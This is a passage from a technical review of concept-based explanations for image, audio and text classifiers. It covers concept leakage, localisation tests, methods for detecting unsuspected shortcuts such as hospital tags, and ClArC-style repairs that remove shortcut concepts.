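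Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues created artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class was "yes" if at least two were true. With only two of the concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because a quarter of the comparisons between a "yes" case and a "no" case are ties. But a jointly trained model with only those two concepts scored 0.999. It had encoded the third concept in its values for the other two, and each of those values predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't help, because the unit did not reliably learn it.

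Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the amount of leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class y, c stands for the true concepts and ĉ for the predicted values. With equal numbers of horses and donkeys, knowing that an animal isn't striped leaves one bit of uncertainty. The encoder's value removes it all, so the leakage is one bit. In practice, researchers have to estimate both terms by training two classifiers, one of which also sees the predicted values. On artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues' estimates generally fell when they planted less leakage, but a few were negative, which true leakage can't be.

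Debole and colleagues instead start with the concepts least correlated with the class, then add the others one at a time. At each step, they compare a classifier that uses the encoder's predicted values with one that uses the true labels. If a classifier using only "young" predicts a person's occupation much better from the predicted values than from the true labels, those values must contain information about something other than youth. Both measures need true concept labels, which the developers of label-free models usually don't have.

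### Does the encoder look at the right part of the picture?

A concept value can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the class. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, an encoder can usually predict tail colour correctly from the wings. But its value for "black tail" will be wrong for black-winged birds with tails of another colour, where someone would need to check the tail itself.

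Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to look for this. For "wing pattern", the heatmaps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour", no method highlighted the legs, whether they had trained the model jointly or independently. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a score in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept, they draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the brightest point of the heatmap. The concept passes if the box contains the body part in its name, as marked by people. The concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of passes, averaged over images and concepts. They repeated the test with eight image networks.

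| Model | Trustworthiness score | Accuracy on birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain concept bottleneck model | 11.7 to 26.2 | 77.2% to 81.5% |
| Label-free model | 12.0 to 32.3 | 77.6% to 81.2% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck model | 10.7 to 46.4 | 77.3% to 82.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 42.4 to 70.5 | 78.6% to 83.7% |

Huang and colleagues blame the usual practice of averaging a network's activations over the whole picture before predicting the concepts. Their model compares small regions of the picture with learned examples of body parts. It was at least as accurate as the plain model, so this result provides no evidence that locating concepts better must reduce accuracy.

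The scores depend on the heatmaps, which can be wrong. Huang and colleagues used one heatmap method for the older models and their own model's internal maps for the new one, so the scores are not strictly comparable. They also got more direct evidence by removing parts of the pictures. In one photograph, the plain model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and 82.7% with the bird's head removed. Across body parts, removing the relevant one reduced concept accuracy much more in the new model than in a version without the modules added to improve localisation.

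Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a larger set of tests of this kind in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They hid either the part of the image that a concept refers to or a part that belongs to another concept, and measured how much the first concept's value changed. It should change much more when the concept's own part is hidden.

| Images | Relevant part hidden | Irrelevant part hidden |
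| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

These results are for plain concept bottleneck models. The encoder for artificial shapes largely passed and the one for birds failed, probably because their training data differed. Raman and colleagues placed each artificial shape independently of the others, so the encoder had to use the shape itself to identify it. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. An encoder can therefore identify a crow from its head and predict its tail colour without using the tail, and the prediction will always match the training label.

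*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features? (2024)* also warns against drawing general conclusions from the heatmap studies without tests on data where each image has its own concept labels. The knee X-rays have such labels, so their concepts may be better than the birds', though some arthritis findings also tend to occur together. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the concept values more consistent, which suggests collecting images where concepts that usually occur together appear separately.

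Their harshest test allowed any change outside the relevant part, including patterns designed to mislead the encoder. In the deepest networks, such changes could shift a concept's value by almost the whole range from 0 to 1, even for the artificial shapes. Patterns designed this way can fool most neural networks, so this result is weak evidence of which parts the encoder uses in ordinary pictures.

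The newer variants didn't solve the problem. On birds, the label-free model's concept values changed by 0.053 with the relevant part hidden and by 0.052 with an irrelevant part hidden. On the artificial shapes, where the plain model did well, a concept embedding model's values changed by 0.380 and 0.355, respectively.

### Swapping encoders and predictors

If "striped" means the same thing in two models, one model's encoder should work with the other's predictor. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They jointly trained five models on the bird photographs with full concept labels, then paired each encoder with the predictors of the other four. Average accuracy fell by 0.49 points, from 70.7% to 70.2%.

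They repeated the test on artificial images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the weight λ on the concept labels.

| λ | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy after swapping | Concepts that match the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy on the classes and about 50% on the concepts. With a low λ, each encoder and its predictor had in effect learned a code that worked only between the two of them, and the concept names no longer meant anything. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. Training one encoder with five predictors, each given a random selection of the concepts, raised the swapped accuracy to 49% when λ was 0.1 but only to 27% when it was 0.01.

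Koh and colleagues' joint bird model also had a λ of 0.01, but the concepts together still had a good deal of weight because the formula adds up the errors on all 112 of them.

Like other consistency checks, the swap test can miss a mistake that all the models share. For example, five encoders that all infer the colour of a bird's tail from its head will work with one another's predictors. The bird models passed the swap test, although a similar model failed Raman and colleagues' test on the same photographs.

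The encoders can also disagree about single images even when the average loss is small. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders gave "grey legs" values of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model mistook the bird for another dark species.

### Is leakage always bad?

Critics make three main complaints about leakage. First, corrections may have unpredictable effects, as with the donkey. Second, users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts. Third, the hidden information may include a shortcut or stop being valid when the data change.

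Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on concept embedding models and on Raman and colleagues' tests, replies that a model without leakage is often useless. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts about as accurately as the independent model did.

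What matters, on this view, is where the extra information is stored. Leakage is "benign" if the model keeps it apart from the part of each concept that an intervention changes, so that a correction doesn't destroy it. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

This term is the error on the class after all concepts have been set to their true values. It rewards the predictor for using the true concepts and the encoder for supplying only the information they leave out, but it doesn't guarantee this division of information. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the division arises because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and supports this with experiments but no proof. Several leaky models that had hardly responded to corrections benefited from them when the term was added.

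On the second complaint, Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics seldom define interpretability precisely enough to test the claim. One possible test is whether the hybrid model's predictor gives the most weight to the same concepts as the leak-free model's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid model's five most heavily weighted concepts were also in the leak-free model's top five. The average overlap was 4.5 between two leak-free models from different training runs, and only 2.0 for a hybrid model trained without the extra term.

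This shows that the hybrid model uses the named concepts sensibly, but not that they account for its answers, because five hundred small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid model was right on at least a quarter of the test images where the leak-free model was wrong, and much of that advantage must come from units without names. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but argues that a leak-free model with the same 22 concepts can't explain any more and makes many more mistakes.

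The third complaint, about shortcuts, matters most for reliability. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it legitimate but doesn't try to refute it, arguing that every neural network can learn shortcuts. That is true, but a bottleneck is supposed to make them easier to see. If one of 500 unlabelled units detects the hospital's tag, a doctor may see a list of sensible findings next to a diagnosis that depends on the tag. A developer who needs the extra accuracy may reasonably accept this risk, but then has to test the model for shortcuts as thoroughly as an ordinary network. Where the named concepts nearly define the class, as the findings on a knee X-ray nearly define the arthritis grade, leakage can add much less accuracy, so the case for preventing it is stronger.

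## Can concept explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

TCAV and most concept bottleneck models start from a list of named concepts, which won't include a shortcut that nobody suspects. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations can still reveal such a shortcut. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a trained network for detecting arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

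### Networks with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five age categories, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To make a faulty network, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

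They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. They took images without it that the network assigned to some other class, added the shortcut, and counted how many predictions moved to the shortcut's class, j:

spurious score = P(prediction with shortcut = j | prediction without shortcut ≠ j)

If adding a tag changes 180 of 200 such predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. They therefore knew which shortcut, if any, each network relied on, which an auditor normally wouldn't know.

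They compared the explanations in three ways:

- Known shortcut: does the explanation of a faulty network point to the shortcut when the image contains it?
- Unknown shortcut: on images without the shortcut, how similar are the explanations of faulty and normal networks? If they are very similar, an auditor who has only such images will see nothing wrong.
- False alarm: on images with the shortcut, how similar are the explanations of normal and faulty networks? If they are very similar, an auditor may reject a network that ignores the shortcut.

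For heatmaps, the researchers scored visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For a known shortcut, they compared the heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut. These are the ranges for four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Tag | Blur | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known shortcut | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 | High |
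| Unknown shortcut | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 | Low |
| False alarm | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 | Low |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but not the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal networks, which ignored it. For the unknown tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the heatmaps of the faulty and normal networks looked different. This difference would not help the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison and sees no tag in the images.

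TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a named concept. As concepts, the researchers used six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They also added the shortcuts as concepts and used a statistical test to compare the scores of faulty and normal networks. The test detected the network's reliance on the tag or the stripe when that shortcut was among the concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur even when blur was included.

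A comparison of the TCAV scores for only the six medical concepts found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks. The test could have missed a real difference, but nothing in the scores would have led anyone to suspect a tag. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps, since it did not indicate that the normal networks relied on the shortcuts.

### Would people reject the faulty network?

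Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Fifty-one participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
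| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and had been warned about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. Without the warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave it a median of 3, one point below the normal network, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and such a rating would be unlikely to stop a release.

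Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. People who had been warned but saw no explanation gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 and the normal one a 3, which is hard to explain except as noise. The participants were judging dog photographs, and doctors looking at X-rays might notice more.

### Searching without a list

One way to look for unsuspected shortcuts is to test many more concepts. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use CLIP to turn written descriptions into concept vectors, so they don't need example pictures. They then look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction. But they fixed their lists of 150 to 300 concepts in advance, and the method can't identify a shortcut that isn't on the list.

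Methods that discover concepts don't start from a list of concepts, but Adebayo and colleagues' main experiments did not include any of these methods. They checked only the first step of ACE, which cuts images into patches before clustering them. This step isolated the tag as a separate patch in only 25% of images and failed for stripes and blur. The result is discouraging, but ACE might still find the tag. If all 50 images of a class had a tag, about 12 would yield a separate patch for it, and those patches might form a cluster.

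Heatmaps of individual pictures, an older method, have a better record of finding shortcuts that nobody planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers trained on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. The heatmaps showed that one classifier, of an older type that isn't a neural network, was using this tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

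Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them. It starts by dividing the class score for each image among the image's pixels. To do this, it works backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

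SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and links those that look alike. To estimate how many groups there are, it computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups are less separate, so the method looks for a large jump between consecutive eigenvalues. A person then inspects the groups.

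For "horse", SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag, with portrait images in one group and landscape images in the other. SpRAy added little here, because individual heatmaps had already revealed the tag.

SpRAy was more useful for the second classifier, a neural network. The researchers had looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. When SpRAy grouped the heatmaps, the groups showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the borders that software had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, these borders were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

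This is good evidence that grouping explanations can expose an unsuspected shortcut, and that looking at heatmaps one by one can miss it. But it is only one success, and Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report how often SpRAy finds shortcuts. SpRAy also groups heatmaps rather than concepts, so a person has to work out what each group has in common. Since the heatmaps are compared by position, a tag that could appear anywhere in a picture might not form a group.

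### Which discovered concepts are shortcuts?

A network may have thousands of concepts, most of them valid, so several recent methods try to pick out the suspicious ones automatically. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, do this for vision transformers, a common type of image network that processes a picture as a set of patches. They train a model similar to a sparse autoencoder that learns concepts in every layer, along with fixed weights for how strongly each concept promotes those in later layers. They call the resulting map a concept circuit.

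Chen and colleagues' rule is that a concept is probably a shortcut if it has a large weight towards a class but rarely appears in pictures of that class. In a network trained on ImageNet, the rule found two naturally occurring shortcuts, "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. The evidence that it works is that both match earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues, whose method relied on people inspecting explanations. Chen and colleagues don't report how many shortcuts the rule misses, and someone still has to name the concepts by looking at the pictures that activate them most.

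The rule would also fail on the hospital tag if the auditor used images from the same hospital. A tag that appears on 98% of pneumonia images has a large weight and appears often, so it meets Chen and colleagues' definition of a "causal" concept. To avoid this, they combined pictures from three collections. A hospital would need X-rays from places where the tag is rare, and it could also use those to measure the drop in accuracy directly.

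Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the classifier's mistakes instead. They extract concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does. For each misclassified image with activations a, they take a small step that makes the correct answer more likely:

a′ = a − d∇L

where L is the error on the correct class and d is the size of the step. If the network has missed a waterbird, the step may switch on "sea background", which the network was expecting. If it has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird, the step may switch that concept off. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates, the net share of missed cases in which the step switches it on and the net share of false positives in which the step switches it off. If these are 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

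Vitry and colleagues first tried this on planted shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Counting only statistically significant correlations, concepts above the threshold had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is correlated with being a woman, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12. They suggest that gender is too abstract for image patches to capture.

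On coloured digits, no concept in an unbiased network scored above 0.7. This leaves room for false alarms, because the threshold is 0.55.

The method doesn't need labels for the shortcut, but it does need misclassified images with correct class labels, and a person to interpret the concepts. An auditor who has such images could also look at the mistakes directly, without using concepts. In the earlier example, a classifier that relied on a tag made about 26 errors on 1,000 X-rays. It wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in about 13 healthy patients, and 8 of those patients' images had a tag, compared with 10 of all 500 healthy images. Someone who looked at the 13 images might well notice the tag. A concept score would be more helpful if there were thousands of mistakes or the shortcut were harder to see.

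*S²COPE* (2026) describes a method that generates written concepts for images. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured stickers are associated with harmless lesions, it produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the stickers. When the team used these concepts to search for images with stickers, 95.5% of the images they selected had one, and they found 83.4% of all the images with stickers. The shortcut occurred naturally in the data, but researchers had known about it for years, and the team used labels for the stickers to choose which concepts to filter on. The experiment shows that the concepts can describe the shortcut, but not that an auditor who didn't suspect the stickers would have picked those concepts out of the list.

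### Naming the shortcut automatically

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) leaves more of the interpretation to language models and studies recordings instead of images. For each of five sounds, the researchers trained one classifier on clips that also contained a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and another on clips without it. The sounds occurred together naturally, but the researchers planted the shortcut by choosing which clips to train on.

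The procedure silences short pieces of a clip to find out which ones affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the most important 10%. Six audio models describe what remains. A language model then lists the concepts that recur in the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and the procedure keeps those on which at least three audio models agree.

To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, Bolaños and colleagues tested them with and without the second sound. The score is the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier got right.

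| Sound and shortcut | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Concept that revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The procedure clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It labelled the fourth, wind, "continuous sound", which is too vague to identify it, but an auditor could listen to the clips. One of the audio models had recognised the wind, but its answer was discarded because the procedure required three models to agree. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

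Bolaños and colleagues count no false alarms here, but they knew which sounds to look for. An auditor who didn't know would also have seen "explosion" and "beep" listed for the applause classifier trained without laughter. The "explosion" was dense applause, and the "beep" was probably music cut off abruptly. A person still has to decide which concepts to investigate.

The study does not compare its method with a simpler search, such as describing the whole clips and listing what often occurs in each class. That search would probably have found laughter and speech. It might also have flagged the clock, which was in the recordings but which the classifier did not use. Looking at the important parts of a clip may therefore help to avoid false leads, but one pair of sounds is very little evidence of this.

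### Shortcuts in text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for natural shortcuts in text classifiers built on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. One task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests patterns, each with a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The procedure removes duplicates and faulty programs from the 625 suggestions, tests the rest for links with the labels on two separate parts of the data, and keeps the ten highest-ranked patterns.

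A pattern can predict the label without affecting the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. They then measure how the classifier's probabilities change. When they checked 100 of the rewritten examples, 94 still had the correct label.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. For instance, BERT was more likely to conclude that the second sentence followed from the first when the two shared more than two words. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that conclusion by an average of 15 points. Removing words such as "not" and "never" from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

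The tenth pattern combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. It had the strongest link with the labels but failed verification for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a pattern that is strongly linked with the labels. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example, because removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing the negations. Only 1% of contradictions had the pattern, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

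Researchers already knew about the word-overlap and negation shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because an earlier study had established which shortcuts each one used. Rediscovering them is a fair test of the procedure, but it doesn't show how often the procedure would find shortcuts that nobody suspected.

On film reviews, the procedure suggested words such as "terrible" and "superb", which is reassuring because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. None of the 13 patterns that could be tested across two collections significantly affected the classifiers when the reviews were rewritten without changing their meaning.

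For a toxic-comment classifier, however, the verified patterns included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so the classifier should respond to them. Verification shows that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person has to judge whether the pattern is a valid reason for the prediction.

The other patterns for toxic comments were more informative. The procedure did not use the data's labels for eight groups of people, such as Muslims and women, but its patterns included words for six of those groups. A simpler method that ranks single words by how strongly they predict toxicity found only insults, and no words for any of the eight groups. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to retrain the classifier's last layer, worst-group accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for single words that had passed the same statistical tests. With another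 repair method, single words did better than the patterns (69.3% against 66.0%).

UNMASK finds candidate shortcuts in the training text and tests them by changing the input and observing the classifier's output. It doesn't use the classifier's activations, which avoids the problem of unfaithful concept vectors but limits the search to patterns that a short program can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't find shortcuts based on topic or style.

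Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to a collection of chatbot answers that people had preferred or rejected. In one part of the collection, answers that mentioned a house from the Harry Potter books had 3.6 times the odds of being preferred. An auditor would be unlikely to list that pattern in advance. However, they attribute it to the particular topics in the data, and they had no classifier to test whether it affected predictions.

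## Does removing an unwanted concept reduce errors?

Once an auditor has found a shortcut, developers can try to make the classifier ignore it. Collecting new images without the shortcut and retraining is slow and expensive. Concept-based repairs instead use a concept vector for the shortcut to change the existing network. Such work has not always aimed to reduce errors. Gupta and Narayanan list 15 works that use explanations to make models more interpretable and 11 that use them to help models generalise.

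### Removing a concept vector

One family of repairs is called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), where "artifact" means a shortcut such as a hospital tag. Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, changes every image's activations while the network is in use. Let h be the activations, v a concept vector of length 1, and z the average activations of images without the shortcut. P-ClArC replaces h with

h′ = h − v(v·h) + v(v·z)

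v·h measures how much of the concept the activations contain. P-ClArC subtracts that amount and adds v·z, the amount in an average clean image. For example, if v is (1, 0), h is (5, 2) and v·z is 1, then h′ = (5, 2) − (5, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 2). Every image now has a first activation of 1, so the rest of the network can't use that activation to tell images apart.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, which trains the network to ignore the concept. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

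loss = classification error + λ(∇s(h)·v)²

Here ∇s(h) is the gradient of the class score, so the penalty is λ times the square of the sensitivity that TCAV measures. With a gradient of (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the sensitivity is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by changing the gradient to (0, 1), which leaves the second activation's influence intact. The layers before h have to stay fixed, or the network could move the concept to a different direction.

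Post-hoc concept bottleneck models allow a more direct edit when they compute the class score as a weighted sum of concept values. If the pneumonia score is 2 × cloudy patch + 3 × hospital tag − 1, a developer can change the 3 to zero. But the tag still affects the diagnosis through leakage if the value for "cloudy patch" also rises when there is a tag.

All these repairs depend on an accurate concept vector. Dreyer and colleagues added shortcuts to images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared the average change with several kinds of concept vector. For one standard network, vectors from linear classifiers had a cosine similarity to the true change of less than 0.6. A simpler vector, the average activations of images with the shortcut minus the average of those without it, had a similarity above 0.9. Delzer and Bender recommend usually taking both sets of images from a single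 class, because otherwise the vector will also include differences between classes.

### Damage to valid concepts

Dreyer and colleagues tested the repairs on four collections of images with three network designs, making 12 tests. They added shortcuts to three of the collections by brightening some hand X-rays, hiding a message in the pixel values of skin photographs, and adding a timestamp to everyday photographs. The fourth collection, of celebrity portraits, already had a shortcut because people with collars were rarely blonde. RR-ClArC raised accuracy by 10 to 28 percentage points on images with the shortcut, but lowered it by up to 5.5 points on clean images. The uncorrected networks had the same amount of extra training, so the training alone doesn't explain the gain.

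A penalty based on heatmaps, which discourages the network from using marked areas of the image, came within two points of RR-ClArC for collars but helped little with brightness. Concept vectors have an advantage for concepts like brightness that have no particular location in the image.

P-ClArC was less reliable. For one network trained on skin photographs, it reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% on clean images, and from 62.9% to 29.6% on images with the shortcut.

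P-ClArC can do this much damage because it assumes that valid concepts are at right angles to the unwanted one. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles are often striped, so removing "hurdle" may also remove some of what the network needs to recognise zebras. Suppose the hurdle vector is (1, 0), stripes on an animal change the activations by (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra score weights the two activations by 2 and 0.5. Stripes then add 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 to the score. Once P-ClArC holds the first activation constant, they add only 0.4.

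To test a worst case, Bareeva and colleagues used computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of bird, in which each of ten background objects appeared with only one kind. When they removed the vectors for all ten objects, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 87–93% to 4–11%, which is no better than guessing.

Their solution, R-ClArC, applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the network has predicted a class associated with the shortcut or when a separate detector has found the shortcut in the image. They tested this on skin photographs that contained plasters, pen marks and reflections of light. The table gives accuracy on clean photographs, then accuracy after the researchers added a reflection to every photograph.

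| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class condition | R-ClArC, both conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.3% / 59.5% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Using both conditions protected accuracy on clean photographs but prevented few errors on those with reflections, partly because the detector missed some of them. The class condition alone prevented more errors but lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean photographs by almost seven points. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection may still harm valid concepts in the images it changes.

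RR-ClArC can avoid some of this damage because developers can apply its penalty to a single class. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiment, the network used timestamps in photographs as a shortcut for recognising a fish, the tench, but it also used similar features to recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC made the network worse at recognising clocks and other classes that relied on such features, while RR-ClArC did not when the researchers limited the penalty to "tench".

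### Using the same labels without a concept vector

To compute a concept vector, developers need to know which images contain the shortcut. Two baselines use those labels directly.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned to detect the valid features and that only the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The size of the smallest group limits how many images DFR can use. If the smallest of four groups has eight images, DFR can train on only 32.

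Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses all the images and can change every layer. It minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, and during training it increases the weights of groups with large losses. One version also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant. If C is 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392. A large network can memorise eight images, so Group DRO also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights.

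Delzer and Bender compared these baselines with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on five image datasets:

- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the background's brightness as the shortcut.
- Smiling: whether a person is smiling, with the boldness of a watermark as the shortcut.
- Blond: whether a person is blond, with gender as the shortcut.
- Tissue: whether a tissue sample contains cancer, with the colour typical of each hospital's images as the shortcut.
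- Follicles: how mature an ovarian follicle is, with its size as the shortcut.

They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, which they left unaltered. In the "both" version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of the images in both classes. In the "one" version, only one class is skewed this way, and the other is evenly split. Each constructed version has 1,000 images, and its smallest groups have eight images for training and two for validation. The table shows mean group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, when the methods had the true shortcut labels.

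| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, both | 51% / 2% | 52% / 5% | 61% / 50% | 79% / 37% | 80% / 54% |
| Squares, one | 68% / 12% | 74% / 50% | 77% / 59% | 85% / 63% | 92% / 81% |
| Smiling, both | 51% / 7% | 58% / 34% | 56% / 5% | 66% / 28% | 69% / 33% |
| Smiling, one | 59% / 1% | 58% / 2% | 64% / 43% | 66% / 14% | 81% / 65% |
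| Blond, both | 73% / 38% | 73% / 36% | 73% / 39% | 74% / 39% | 75% / 56% |
| Blond, one | 76% / 41% | 77% / 42% | 77% / 43% | 77% / 56% | 79% / 66% |
| Tissue, both | 55% / 9% | 63% / 23% | 73% / 54% | 72% / 63% | 81% / 69% |
| Tissue, one | 75% / 42% | 82% / 61% | 81% / 76% | 82% / 65% | 75% / 55% |
| Follicles | 73% / 48% | 83% / 71% | 79% / 67% | 77% / 67% | 80% / 67% |
| Average | 65% / 22% | 69% / 36% | 71% / 48% | 75% / 48% | 79% / 61% |

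Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the baselines. The RR-ClArC results support this, with a higher mean group accuracy than both baselines on seven of the nine datasets and a clear lead in average worst-group accuracy. The P-ClArC results support it only in part, because its average worst-group accuracy was the same as Group DRO's, and it did better than Group DRO on four datasets, worse on four and equally well on one.

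P-ClArC didn't collapse here as it had in the earlier experiments, probably because Delzer and Bender tried many settings and trained the later layers to adapt to the projection. They don't report results for the same extra training without the projection.

The experiment also put the baselines at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images that weren't used to train the network, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to use the same data, so they gave DFR images from the original training set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, which left DFR with almost nothing to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it did better than both ClArC methods. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that had already learned the shortcut.

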